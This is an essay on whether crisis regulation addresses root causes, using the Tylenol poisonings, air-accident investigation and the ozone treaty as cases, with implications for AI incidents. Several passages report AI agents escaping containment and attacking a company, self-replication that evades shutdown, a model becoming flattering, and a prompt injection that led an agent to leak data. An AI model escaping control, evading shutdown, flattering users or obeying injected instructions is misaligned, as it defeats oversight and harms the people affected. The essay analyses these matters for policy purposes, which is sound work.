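# Crisis responses that addressed root causes: Tylenol tampering, air accidents, ozone depletion and what they imply for AI

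## Three crises and the question they raise

Crisis-driven regulation means making new rules after a disaster, crime or scare has drawn attention to a danger. Oil spills, reactor accidents and bank failures have all led to it. Critics commonly complain that lawmakers act in a hurry and address the visible symptom, or the most convenient target, without changing the root cause, which is the underlying condition that will keep producing the same kind of harm.

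Writers on the subject usually cite three crisis responses as exceptions because they addressed root causes: tamper-evident packaging after the Tylenol poisonings of 1982, the independent investigation of air accidents, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These exceptions now matter in practice to people who work on AI risks, because AI agents broke out of company test environments in 2026 and a worse incident may follow. It is far from obvious that governments would then fix its cause.

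### The complaint about crisis policy

The complaint is sharpest in writing on finance. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2014) describes a pattern in major US financial laws that Romano, a Yale law professor, finds regular enough to call an iron law. In Romano's account, Congress legislates only in a crisis, when it knows little about what has just happened, so it adopts "off-the-rack solutions" that fit the problem badly. The flaws then last because the American system of checks and balances makes statutes hard to amend or repeal. One of Romano's main examples is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the 2008 financial crisis. It banned banks from trading for their own profit (the Volcker rule) and created a consumer protection bureau. Romano argues that advocates had both proposals ready, and that legislators adopted them because they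 felt they had to move fast. Romano's earlier essay, *Regulating in the Dark*, proposed more use of sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it, so that they have to review it after the crisis has passed. The Regulatory Review summarises this proposal in *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013).

In security, the same mistake is to defend against the details of the last attack. The security specialist Schneier (2009) wrote in *Beyond Security Theater* that if airports screen shoes and confiscate liquids, terrorists can hide explosives elsewhere and use solids, and if a government spends billions defending railways, they can bomb a shopping mall. This shift of harm to another route is known as displacement. Schneier would spend the money on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which are useful whatever the plot is.

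People can also use a shock to pursue a goal they already had. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, notes that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. It also cites COVID-19, which did not lead to a worldwide ban on the riskiest gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make viruses more lethal or infectious, even though scientists could not rule out that the pandemic had begun with a laboratory leak.

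It is less clear how far the complaint holds in general. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes the view that crisis laws in finance, Romano's own field, are panicked and ill-conceived. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, note that researchers have hardly tested even the simpler claim that crises spur regulation. Some shocks change little, and they suggest US mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as examples. Some reforms arrive without a shock, as the Acid Rain Program did in the Clean Air Act of 1990.

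### The three cases

In 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of Extra-Strength Tylenol, a painkiller that was then the leading over-the-counter drug in the United States. Seven people died. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled the product and had it back on the shelves in a safer format two months later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence*. Prosecutors never charged anyone with the murders, but drug and food makers adopted seals that show when someone has opened a container, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made such packaging compulsory for most over-the-counter drugs.

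Air accident investigation in the US developed over decades rather than from a single founding disaster. Congress made the Department of Commerce responsible for finding the causes of accidents in 1926, and the Civil Aeronautics Board took over in 1940. In 1967 Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within a new Department of Transportation. In 1974 it separated the board from the department, because the department runs and regulates parts of the system whose faults an accident may expose. The board determines an accident's probable cause and issues safety recommendations, which recipients may decline, but it cannot write rules. It has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents since 1967, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

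In 1974 scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used mainly in refrigeration and aerosol sprays, could damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. Governments signed a framework agreement, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985. Two months later British researchers reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 with binding limits. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, published by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, reports that production of CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances fell 98% over the following decades.

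People cite these three responses because they worked, but a feature they all share may be just as common among responses that failed.

### From a shock to a rule

Political scientists have a fairly settled vocabulary for what happens between a shock and a new rule, and much of it comes from a 1984 book by John Kingdon. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises Kingdon's picture of policymaking as three separate streams: problems that compete for attention, policies that their advocates present as solutions, and politics (who holds office, what interest groups prefer, and how elected officials read the national mood). When the streams join, a window opens for people who want a change.

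A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. Kingdon used the term loosely, and Thomas Birkland defined it more precisely in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under Birkland's definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, harms a particular area or community or reveals that it could be harmed, and becomes known to the public and policymakers almost simultaneously. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

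If the event does attract attention, it opens the agenda. In quiet times, a settled arrangement often controls how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) calls this a "policy monopoly", a term from the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones. Under such a monopoly, policy can stay unchanged for a long time. A disaster may break it by exposing a failure, but many disasters do not. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which one-off events tended not to open a window for policy change, and experience of the same problem had to build up first. They add that sudden, severe events carry more weight, but that a good deal also depends on how people frame the problem and which agencies and laws already exist.

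Advocates then compete to define what the event meant, using stories to press for the changes they favour, as *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes. On a bitterly divided issue, this contest can end without any change. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which dominate the agenda but seldom change the law. Meanwhile, agencies, legislative committees, think tanks and often an official commission begin to look into the causes, in the sequence that Balleisen and colleagues lay out in the *Introduction* (2017) to their book on policy shocks.

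The window stays open only about as long as the public and the media are watching the disaster and the recovery from it, and a careful inquiry can easily take longer. The NTSB took more than seventeen months to complete its investigation of the door plug that came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024. Legislators who want to act before attention fades will mostly choose among solutions that someone has already prepared, which is what Romano objects to. But a ready-made solution can be a good one. Substitutes for CFCs were close at hand when governments negotiated over ozone, and GESDA counts this among the reasons for the treaty's success. A lot depends on whether the people who prepared the solution had identified the right cause.

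The last step is to make the choice binding. Within one country, a legislature typically passes a statute and leaves the details to an agency, which writes and enforces the binding rules. Between countries, governments negotiate a treaty, ratify it and pass their own laws to carry it out. The ozone negotiators worked in two stages, agreeing first on a convention with broad aims and then on a protocol with specific duties.

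A new law after a disaster is weak evidence that anyone has understood the cause. DeLeo and colleagues observe that many policies that follow disasters simply send more money to existing institutions and programmes. In a 2018 workshop paper, Birkland found it appealing to think that focusing events hasten policies for the "real" problem, but said the idea needed careful scrutiny. Some events do bring substantial change. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 changed both spill prevention and spill response.

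### How the cases differ in kind

Only the Tylenol poisonings follow this path closely. They were a single crime that came without warning, and officials learned of them at about the same time as everyone else. They were also deliberate, so Schneier's worry fully applies, because a poisoner can look for a way around a new barrier and imitators can choose other products. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the FDA counted more than 270 incidents of product tampering in the month after the deaths, and some copycats moved on to food.

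The aviation case is a long series of accidents. Any major crash may be a focusing event, but people admire the standing system that uses each crash as evidence. Federal investigation of air accidents is a century old, so nobody has to invent a response while a crash is still in the news. This is closer to a routine than a crisis response. The aviation case also lacks an adversary, since pilots and mechanics do not want to defeat the next safety measure, though an airline or manufacturer may want to avoid paying for it.

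Ozone loss was a slow harm that scientists predicted before anyone observed it, and it came from lawful products used as intended. By Birkland's definition, it barely counts as a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues concluded the same about COVID-19, which they describe as slow in onset and long in duration. Problems of this type usually reach the agenda through indicators, meaning statistics and measurements that accumulate over time. But DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp distinction, because indicators that mount quickly enough can have much the same effect as a sudden disaster. The discovery of the ozone hole may have had that effect on the negotiations of 1986 and 1987, but it cannot explain the Vienna Convention, which governments had already signed.

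The term "crisis response" therefore covers a reaction to a crime, a permanent institution and a treaty prompted by a forecast. A lesson from one may not apply to the others or to AI.

### What a rogue AI outbreak would be

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, often with little supervision. In a rogue AI outbreak, such agents would run and copy themselves outside anyone's authorised control, on computers nobody had given them.

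The idea predates the incidents of 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023 for an agent's ability to acquire and manage resources, evade shutdown and cope with new obstacles. METR (2024) then described how rogue replicating agents, controlled by no person or organisation, might emerge and cause harm. The word "outbreak" suits the account in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which the copies form a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task and that no single party has the authority to shut down everywhere it runs. Remedies after an outbreak look unattractive. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a RAND report that explores high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down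 the global internet.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. That is a fair criticism of headlines about rebellious machines, but the definition above is based on permission and control and assumes nothing about what an agent intends, or whether it intends anything.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken out of containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that many people called the incident a "warning shot". It was an escape rather than an outbreak, which would require copies that keep themselves running after the developer has tried to stop them.

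In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is roughly a focusing event. It is an incident, short of the final catastrophe, that might move people to prevent the catastrophe. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post that argues for halting the development of more capable general AI, sets out what a successful warning shot would take. The incident has to come early enough and be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development. A workable policy should also be ready, with well-placed advocates behind it. The post concludes that quite plausibly no incident will produce an adequate response, though it leaves the case of an escaped rogue AI for later work. It counts hostility to AI as part of success because its goal is a halt. Targeted reform, meaning a lasting change that addresses a root cause with little burden on anything else, might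 need much less hostility.

*Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful. Governments are bad at acting on forecasts but better at responding to failures, so an incident would make stronger rules easier to discuss. Governments might still draw the wrong lesson from it, so the post argues for preparing in advance.

*If Anyone Builds It* expresses doubt, partly based on a comparison with aviation. After a crash, investigators work out in detail what went wrong. (The page credits the Federal Aviation Administration with this, but the NTSB leads the investigations.) When an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. If the comparison is right, an outbreak could have the whole world's attention without anyone being able to identify its cause.

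Competing remedies appeared soon after the July escape. By 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the chief executive of Hugging Face was calling for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. The executive was ambivalent about a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security throttle or terminate a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". When Booth wrote on 24 July, the public did not yet know how long the agents had been running or what prompt OpenAI had given them.

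## What makes a response reach a root cause

A critic who says a law missed the root cause of a disaster needs a way to identify that cause. The usual way is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. In this sense, a root cause is a condition some way back from the harm that passes two tests: if it had been different, this harm would not have occurred, and changing it now will prevent other harms of the same type. A proximate cause, the last event or act that directly produced the harm, often passes only the first test.

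The gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in December 1984, shows the difference between a trigger and a root cause. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the MIT engineer Leveson recounts that a maintenance worker washing pipes at the Union Carbide plant left out a slip disk, a plate that seals off part of the pipework. But the plant's managers had already eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce. A similar leak the year before had done far less damage. Leveson concludes that if the worker had inserted the disk, something else would have triggered an accident.

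Neither check concerns who deserves punishment. In *Human error*, the psychologist Reason (2000) contrasts a "person approach", which attributes accidents to the carelessness or forgetfulness of the people nearest to them, with a "system approach", which focuses on the conditions those people work under. The person approach leads to posters, retraining and discipline. Reason grants that blaming individuals is emotionally more satisfying, but points out that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors whoever is on duty.

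*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital whose response to an error did not prevent it from happening again. A patient received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation after an assistant brought a second lens into the room and the double check failed. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's own responsibility for selecting the lens, set up training and put up a poster. A year later, a different surgeon there selected the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient.

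Investigators can easily mistake a correlation for a cause, because they often begin by looking for correlations. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024), a technical standard for the department's sites and contractors, describes a method called change analysis, in which investigators compare the incident with an occasion when the same work went well and list the differences. They then have to work out which differences had any effect. In one example, a worker with a jackhammer hit a 13.2-kilovolt cable on a project that an environmental group had taken over from the usual managers. The change of managers counts as a cause rather than a coincidence only because the new group dropped the safety review that could have identified the hazard.

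### Tools for finding causes

The simplest tool is to keep asking why. Taiichi Ohno made "five whys" central to Toyota's production system, and many hospitals later adopted it. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) retells the example that teachers like best. Harsh cleaning chemicals were damaging the Washington Monument. Cleaners needed them to remove pigeon droppings. The pigeons came to eat spiders, the spiders came to eat midges, and the midges came because the monument was the first to light up at night. The solution was to turn the lights on an hour later.

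Most of this story is wrong. The building was the Lincoln Memorial, and the damage came from the water used for cleaning, not from pigeons. Midges did swarm to the lights, and turning the lights on an hour later cut their numbers by about 85%. But tourists who had driven hundreds of miles to take photographs complained every day, so the delay ended.

Card's main objection to five whys is that a single chain of questions leaves out nearly all of an incident's causes. If a nurse gives a patient someone else's medicine, one team might trace the error to a missing wristband, a jammed label printer and poor printer design. Another might trace it to patients with similar names in one room, too few nurses to move them, a norovirus outbreak among the staff and a culture of just getting the job done. Both chains are correct. Card's full diagram of the incident has 30 causal pathways and more than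 75 causes and contributing factors. A single root cause from five whys would be less than 3% of these. The Department of Energy accepts the method for finding apparent causes but does not prefer it for root causes.

A fault tree keeps the branches. The analyst puts the harm at the top and works down through the faults that must come first, linking them with AND where the harm needs all of them and with OR where any one is enough. Suppose that harm H requires fault A together with either B or C:

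H = A AND (B OR C)

Removing A prevents H, but removing B does not, because C can take B's place. If B happened in a particular case and C did not, the harm in that case would not have occurred without B, so B passes the first check but fails the second. Many proximate causes are like B, and many reforms close one route to a harm but leave another open.

In Reason's own model, the defences of a hazardous system, such as alarms, physical barriers, trained staff and procedures, are like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, as when the Chernobyl operators switched off one safety system after another. Others come from latent conditions that designers, managers and procedure writers created, sometimes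 years before. These include understaffing, alarms that nobody trusts and procedures that nobody can follow. Reason thinks it is better to target latent conditions, because people can find and fix them before anything goes wrong, while active failures are hard to foresee in detail.

The jackhammer accident fits this pattern. The planners used preliminary drawings that did not show the cable. Nobody obtained an indoor excavation permit, because the pipefitters and the planner did not know they needed one. The worker wore no suitable protective equipment, because no rule required any for jackhammering. An accurate drawing or a permit check might have kept the worker away from the cable, and suitable equipment might have reduced the injury.

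The cheese model works less well when no component fails. Leveson cites the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander, whose components behaved exactly as designed but interacted in ways that led to the loss of both craft. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers first set constraints on the system, such as a maximum reactor pressure. A controller, either a person or software, then acts on its estimate of the system's current state and updates that estimate from feedback. If the feedback is missing or the estimate is wrong, the controller can do the wrong thing even though no part has broken.

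Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, sorts causes into three levels. The lowest level consists of the events that directly lead to the loss, such as an explosion, which are usually unique to one accident. The middle level consists of conditions, such as a bad valve design or an operator who missed something, that may recur in similar accidents. The top level consists of systemic factors, including production pressure, complacency and poor learning from earlier incidents, that contribute to many different losses across an organisation or industry. Leveson expects work on the top level to bring the broadest gains. That is plausible, but complacency is much harder to legislate against than bad valve design.

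According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and so its results. The domino model of the 1930s pictured an accident as five falling dominoes, four of which focused mainly on the person as the cause, so investigators who used it were likely to conclude that a person had caused the accident.

### Where to stop

Every cause has its own cause, so investigators can always ask why again, which creates a stopping problem. Leveson holds that a chain of events has no well-defined start, and that what people name as the root cause depends on their rule for stopping.

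Leveson's example is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew had clearance for an approach via a radio beacon called Rozo. The approach chart labelled Rozo with the letter R, so a pilot typed R into the flight computer, where R stood for a different beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the turn: the pilot did not verify the new course; the crew skipped a cross-check; the chart and the computer used different identifiers; the computer gave no warning that the beacon was not the nearest one; the airline had not trained its pilots for this; the chart's publisher had not told airlines about the mismatch; and no worldwide standard governed such databases. Each explanation fully accounts for the turn, and each would lead to a different reform.

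People who want someone to blame tend to stop investigating early. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a search for causes that ends at the person or group closest to the accident who could have acted differently. Organisations also have their own reasons to stop. Peerally and colleagues report that hospital teams may settle on a cause that suits everyone involved and leave out causes the hospital cannot fix.

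Going further back is not necessarily better. Card argues that if someone could install one perfect safeguard anywhere in the medication example, the best place would be right next to the harm. A device that made it impossible to give a drug without checking the wristband would make the printer, the staffing and the culture irrelevant to this kind of error. The lack of such a device can still be a root cause by the definition above, because it is a standing condition, present on every shift, one step behind the nurse's momentary failure to check. One possible stopping rule is to go back until reaching a condition that somebody can change and that matters for more than one accident, and to go further only if a deeper change would prevent more harm for the same effort.

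### The case against root causes

Some safety researchers would drop the term "root cause". Cook, a physician, calls attributing an accident to a root cause "fundamentally wrong" in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He reasons that hospitals, power stations and transport systems have so many layers of defence that one failure cannot cause a catastrophe. It takes several small failures at once, each necessary but none sufficient. In his view, singling out one of them as the cause reflects a social need to blame something specific and does little to explain how the system failed. The safety writers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel also hold that accidents come from conditions that are sufficient only in combination.

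In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the company's explanation that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the flattery. If that is right, no single change can be called the root cause.

Cook's argument rules out a unique root cause, but a response only needs a cause that somebody can change. If every one of the failures was necessary, changing any one of them would have prevented the accident. Card similarly says that good targets may lie anywhere along any causal pathway. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of AI incidents partly so that different people can see what they could do. When hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into sending out private data, one remedy is to filter the agent's inputs better and another is to block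 it from sites known to carry such text.

Cook has a second argument, which I find harder to answer in general.

The small failures inside a complex system keep changing, so an exact repeat of the last accident is already very unlikely. A remedy that blocks the last step of that accident prevents little, and the added complexity creates new ways to fail. A response can prevent more when it removes a condition that the next accidents would share with the last one. All ozone-depleting substances carry chlorine or bromine into the stratosphere, but errors on a hospital ward may have much less in common. Peerally and colleagues recommend analysing many incidents together, partly because the need to redesign a product may become clear only when the same problem appears in many hospitals.

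### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests for a response to a crisis:

1. Does the measure act on a condition that the harm needed?
2. Does it stop variants of the harm as well as a repeat of the same event?
3. Does it last, without displacement of the harm to another product, method or place?
4. Is its burden proportionate, with little of it falling on people and activities that did not contribute to the harm?

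The first test excludes measures aimed at a coincidence or an old grievance. Passing it requires evidence, which can disappear. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers and operators to preserve records of what users and agents did, what permissions the agents had, and the organisation's design decisions and approvals. Without such records, investigators can only guess which conditions were necessary for the harm.

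The result of the second test depends on how broadly one defines the type of harm. Almost any measure looks successful under a narrow definition, but every measure fails under a very broad one, so a fair comparison of remedies requires settling the definition first.

A measure can fail the third test in two ways. First, people may abandon it, as they did with the delayed lights at the Lincoln Memorial, or never carry it out. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement only 45% to 70% of the actions that their investigations recommend. Second, the harm may move elsewhere, either because a criminal moves it deliberately or without anyone intending it. Cook observes that new technology often removes small, familiar failures but makes rare and much larger ones possible.

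The fourth test is needed because extreme measures can easily pass the other three. Grounding every aircraft, for example, would end air accidents permanently. Peerally and colleagues also warn of a less obvious waste, in which an organisation spends heavily to prevent one very rare event and neglects the conditions that allowed it. No formula determines how much burden is too much, and people who agree about the causes of a disaster may still disagree about that.

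Investigators can often apply the first two tests within months, but the third takes years of experience, and so does much of the fourth.

### The Tylenol murders as an example

According to the usual account of the 1982 Tylenol murders, someone took bottles from shop shelves, put cyanide into some of the capsules and returned the bottles for strangers to buy. If the type of harm is secret poisoning of goods that people buy and consume, the obvious candidates for the root cause are the poisoner's motive, open access to bottles on the shelves, and capsules that anyone could pull apart.

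The motive easily passes the first test, because there would have been no murders without someone who wanted to poison strangers. Most of the blame belongs there too. But nobody has established the motive or identified the poisoner, so the government had no way to change that motive. An arrest would have removed one poisoner and perhaps deterred others, but the opportunity would have remained, and the hundreds of tampering incidents that the FDA counted in the month after the murders suggest that many other people were willing to use it.

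Open access looks like a better candidate, but a rule restricting it fails either the third test or the fourth, depending on how far it goes. If shops had moved medicines behind the counter, a stranger could no longer have handled a bottle and put it back, though a dishonest employee still could have. The larger difficulty is that some copycats turned to food. A rule that covered only medicines would invite poisoners to switch to groceries, and one that covered groceries too would end self-service shopping for millions of innocent people.

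The capsules were a more specific weakness. A person can open a capsule's two-part gelatin shell, replace the powder and close it again. Replacing capsules with solid tablets, which have no space to fill, would have stopped this method, with moderate expense for manufacturers and moderate inconvenience for patients who find capsules easier to swallow. It would not have protected liquid medicine or jars of food. In the fault tree, the capsule is B, and the other products that a poisoner could contaminate are C.

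All three candidates leave out another condition the murders needed, that buyers could not see that someone had opened the bottles. The same condition holds for liquids and jars, so tamper-evident packaging covers more variants than a ban on capsules, and it lets shops keep their open shelves. It acts close to the harm and does not address the poisoner's motive, which is not a defect if Card is right about where safeguards work best. But it is still only one layer of defence in Reason's Swiss cheese model. It protects only buyers who look at the seal and understand what a broken one means, and only against a poisoner who cannot get round it.

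## Tamper-evident packaging after the 1982 Tylenol poisonings

On the morning of 29 September 1982, Mary Kellerman, a 12-year-old from Elk Grove, Illinois, took one Extra-Strength Tylenol capsule for a cold and died before 10 a.m. Six miles away in Arlington Heights, Adam Janus took two capsules from a bottle he had just bought and died within hours. His brother Stanley and sister-in-law Theresa, at his home with the family, took capsules for their headaches and died too. Three more women in the Chicago area took poisoned capsules that week: Mary Reiner, Mary McFarland and Paula Prince. Officials warned the public at a press conference on 1 October, but Prince was already dead in her apartment, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves*. Pharmacy Times' *Changes in the Law Result from OTC Drug Product Tampering* recounts that two off-duty firefighters had helped to make the connection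 when they were listening to police radios at home and noticed that two reports mentioned the same painkiller.

In October 1982, the FDA commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, told Congress why the agency thought someone had put cyanide in the capsules after they left the factory, most likely in the shops. The capsules came from two plants, in Pennsylvania and Texas, and were made at three different times, yet all the poisonings happened around Chicago within a few days. Cyanide starts to corrode a gelatin capsule after six or seven days, and the damage to these capsules was only beginning. One victim's bottle held both Regular and Extra-Strength capsules, which the plants made in physically separate processes, and only the Extra-Strength ones contained cyanide. An Alaska Senate file (Ziegler, 1983) reproduces Hayes's testimony and the rule the FDA issued that November.

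McNeil Consumer Products, the Johnson & Johnson company that made Tylenol, withdrew one production lot nationwide on 30 September and another on 1 October, along with all Extra-Strength capsules in greater Chicago. On 4 October the FDA heard about a man in Oroville, California, who had fallen ill and later recovered. His capsules contained strychnine. The next day McNeil told retailers nationwide to remove both strengths of capsule from sale. The recall covered about 31 million bottles, worth around $100 million. One bottle that the FDA collected from a Chicago shop contained cyanide, so clearing the shelves may have saved a life.

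There were real copycats, but probably far fewer than people often claim. Smithsonian Magazine and Time both put the number of tampering incidents in the following month at about 270. The FDA's rule gives the same number, but for incidents the agency had investigated in which Tylenol might have caused a death or illness, and the FDA had not confirmed any cyanide poisoning from Tylenol beyond the Chicago cases. So the figure does not show that hundreds of people were ready to imitate the crime. The genuine cases included the strychnine in Oroville, a mouthwash contaminated with acid, and Excedrin, another painkiller, laced with mercuric chloride in Colorado.

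Hayes testified on 15 October before a House subcommittee, in a hearing published as *Tamper-resistant packaging for over-the-counter drugs* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 1983). Members of Congress criticised the FDA for never having considered the danger, and the drug industry itself asked for federal action. The FDA published its rule on 5 November, 37 days after the first deaths.

### How the rule works

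The poisoned Tylenol met every packaging requirement then in force. Each bottle had a snap-on plastic cap and a wad of cotton in the neck, and came in a cardboard carton. Neither the bottle nor the carton had a seal, so a person could open and reclose both without visible damage.

The new rule (21 CFR 211.132) required most over-the-counter drugs to have "an indicator or barrier to entry" that would visibly show buyers whether someone had breached or removed it. The FDA listed eleven kinds of packaging that could meet this standard, including shrink bands, foil seals under the cap, blister packs and caps that break on opening, and left the choice to manufacturers. The barrier also had to have a distinctive design, such as a printed pattern or logo, so that a poisoner could not cut it off and replace it with ordinary tape or clear plastic.

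Each package had to carry a statement telling buyers which feature to check, placed where it would stay intact if the feature was missing. The FDA had learned the need for this from eye products. It had required seals on them since 1972, because shoppers were using them in the shop and putting them back, but no label had to mention the seal. A buyer who does not know that a bottle should have a seal is unlikely to notice if it is missing. By 1982 the agency knew of recent injuries that might have come from tampering with these sealed products. The FDA also treated any claim that a package was "tamper-proof" as false, since no package is.

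The rule covered medicines that people swallow, inhale, insert or put in their eyes, as well as mouthwashes and vaginal products sold as cosmetics. A companion rule covered contact lens solutions. The FDA exempted skin products, toothpastes and insulin because it thought tampering with them was less likely or would do less harm. It later exempted lozenges too, and manufacturers could petition for other exemptions.

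The deadlines came in three steps:

- From 7 February 1983, manufacturers had to put the products most open to tampering, including capsules and liquids, in the new packaging.
- From 5 May 1983, the packaging requirement extended to tablets and suppositories, and every covered product needed the label statement and the distinctive design.
- From 6 February 1984, shops could no longer sell older stock without tamper-resistant packaging.

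The rule did not require packages to pass a performance test. *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation* (Hamm, 1983) contrasted it with the rules for child-resistant packaging under a 1970 law, which required closures to pass set trials before they could be called child-resistant. Whether a package shows "visible evidence" of tampering is a matter of personal judgement, and members of a consumer focus group disagreed even about whether a seal over a bottle's mouth was enough.

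### Why it took only 37 days

Tamper-resistant packaging already existed in 1982. Hamm traces it to the early 1900s, when companies used it to prevent pilfering and to stop shoppers from sampling goods or switching caps to pay a lower price. The FDA estimated that 10% to 30% of the packages its rule affected were already of an acceptable type and needed only new labels and distinctive markings.

The FDA also had the legal power to act without a new statute. It could already set good manufacturing practices for drugs, including containers that protected them from foreseeable contamination, but it had not applied this power to tampering, which Hayes described as "uncommon and sporadic". US agencies normally publish a proposal and collect comments before they issue a binding rule. The FDA issued its rule first and invited comments afterwards, arguing that delay would endanger the public because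 each widely reported tampering made another more likely.

Manufacturers wanted the federal rule because, without it, a company that sold nationally could have faced different packaging requirements in every state. Cook County, which includes Chicago, passed an ordinance on 4 October requiring sealed containers for all over-the-counter drugs, and Chicago was considering its own. Johnson & Johnson (1982) told the health secretary, Richard Schweiker, that a uniform federal regulation was necessary to restore consumer confidence and to give the industry "a rational framework" for selling its products nationwide. The FDA declared that its rule overrode any state or local packaging requirement that differed from it.

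The industry also did much of the drafting. At Hayes's suggestion, the Proprietary Association, the trade body for makers of non-prescription drugs, set up a joint committee on product security. A committee of technical experts began meeting on 7 October, and a week later the association's board recommended a standard very close to the one the FDA adopted. The Christian Science Monitor's *US revises package rules for over-the-counter drugs* (1982) reported that the government announced the rule with the industry's backing. Romano criticises off-the-rack solutions of this kind in financial law, but this one suited the problem because investigators had already worked out how the poisoner got at the capsules.

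Tamper-evident packaging was not expensive. The FDA expected the rule to affect about 2 billion packages a year and to add one or two cents to the cost of each, or $20 million to $40 million in total, plus $5 million to $10 million for new labels. The real cost was probably higher. In the spring of 1983, Hamm surveyed drug companies and received 14 usable replies, which put the average cost at about 3.7 cents a package. New equipment accounted for roughly half of that. The figure left out the cost of slower production, although packaging lines ran 19% slower on average. If 3.7 cents were typical, the total would have been about $74 million a year.

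Shop prices rose by more than that, by nearly 17 cents a package in Hamm's small sample. Packaging cannot explain the whole increase, because two of the three products Hamm bought repeatedly also became more expensive, even though they had come in acceptable packages from the start.

The FDA expected most manufacturers to change their packaging even without a rule, to win back customers or to satisfy local laws. That makes the federal rule look cheaper, because companies would have spent much of the money anyway, but it also means the seals can't be credited entirely to the rule. The rule added a common standard, a compulsory label and a deadline for companies that might have put off the change.

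### Capsules and five more deaths

In February 1986 Diane Elsroth died in Westchester County, New York, after taking Tylenol capsules that contained cyanide. The capsules came in the sealed packaging that Johnson & Johnson had introduced after 1982, which had glued carton flaps, a plastic band around the cap and neck, and a foil seal under the cap. The same year, cyanide in Excedrin capsules killed Bruce Nickell and Sue Snow in Washington State. Stella Nickell had poisoned Bruce, her husband. To make his death look like random tampering, which would bring a larger insurance payment, she also contaminated the Excedrin that Snow bought. Seals on store products could not have protected Bruce Nickell from his wife, but Snow was the kind of buyer the FDA had hoped to protect.

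Even critics of the industry doubted that better packaging rules could do much more. After the Westchester death, a lawyer for the consumer group Public Citizen said that "there is not a lot the agency can do", according to Drug Topics' *Amid tampering crisis, magazine urges caution*.

After the Westchester death, Johnson & Johnson changed the product instead. It stopped selling Tylenol in capsules and offered to exchange customers' capsules for caplets, solid capsule-shaped tablets it had introduced in 1984. According to Citeline's *Acceptable Tamper-Resistant Packaging*, the FDA later noted that many makers of unsealed capsules had also voluntarily switched to sealed capsules or other forms since 1986.

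The FDA next amended its rules in February 1989. Drugs in two-piece hard gelatin capsules now needed two tamper-resistant features on the package, or one if the manufacturer also sealed the capsules. The amendment took effect a year later.

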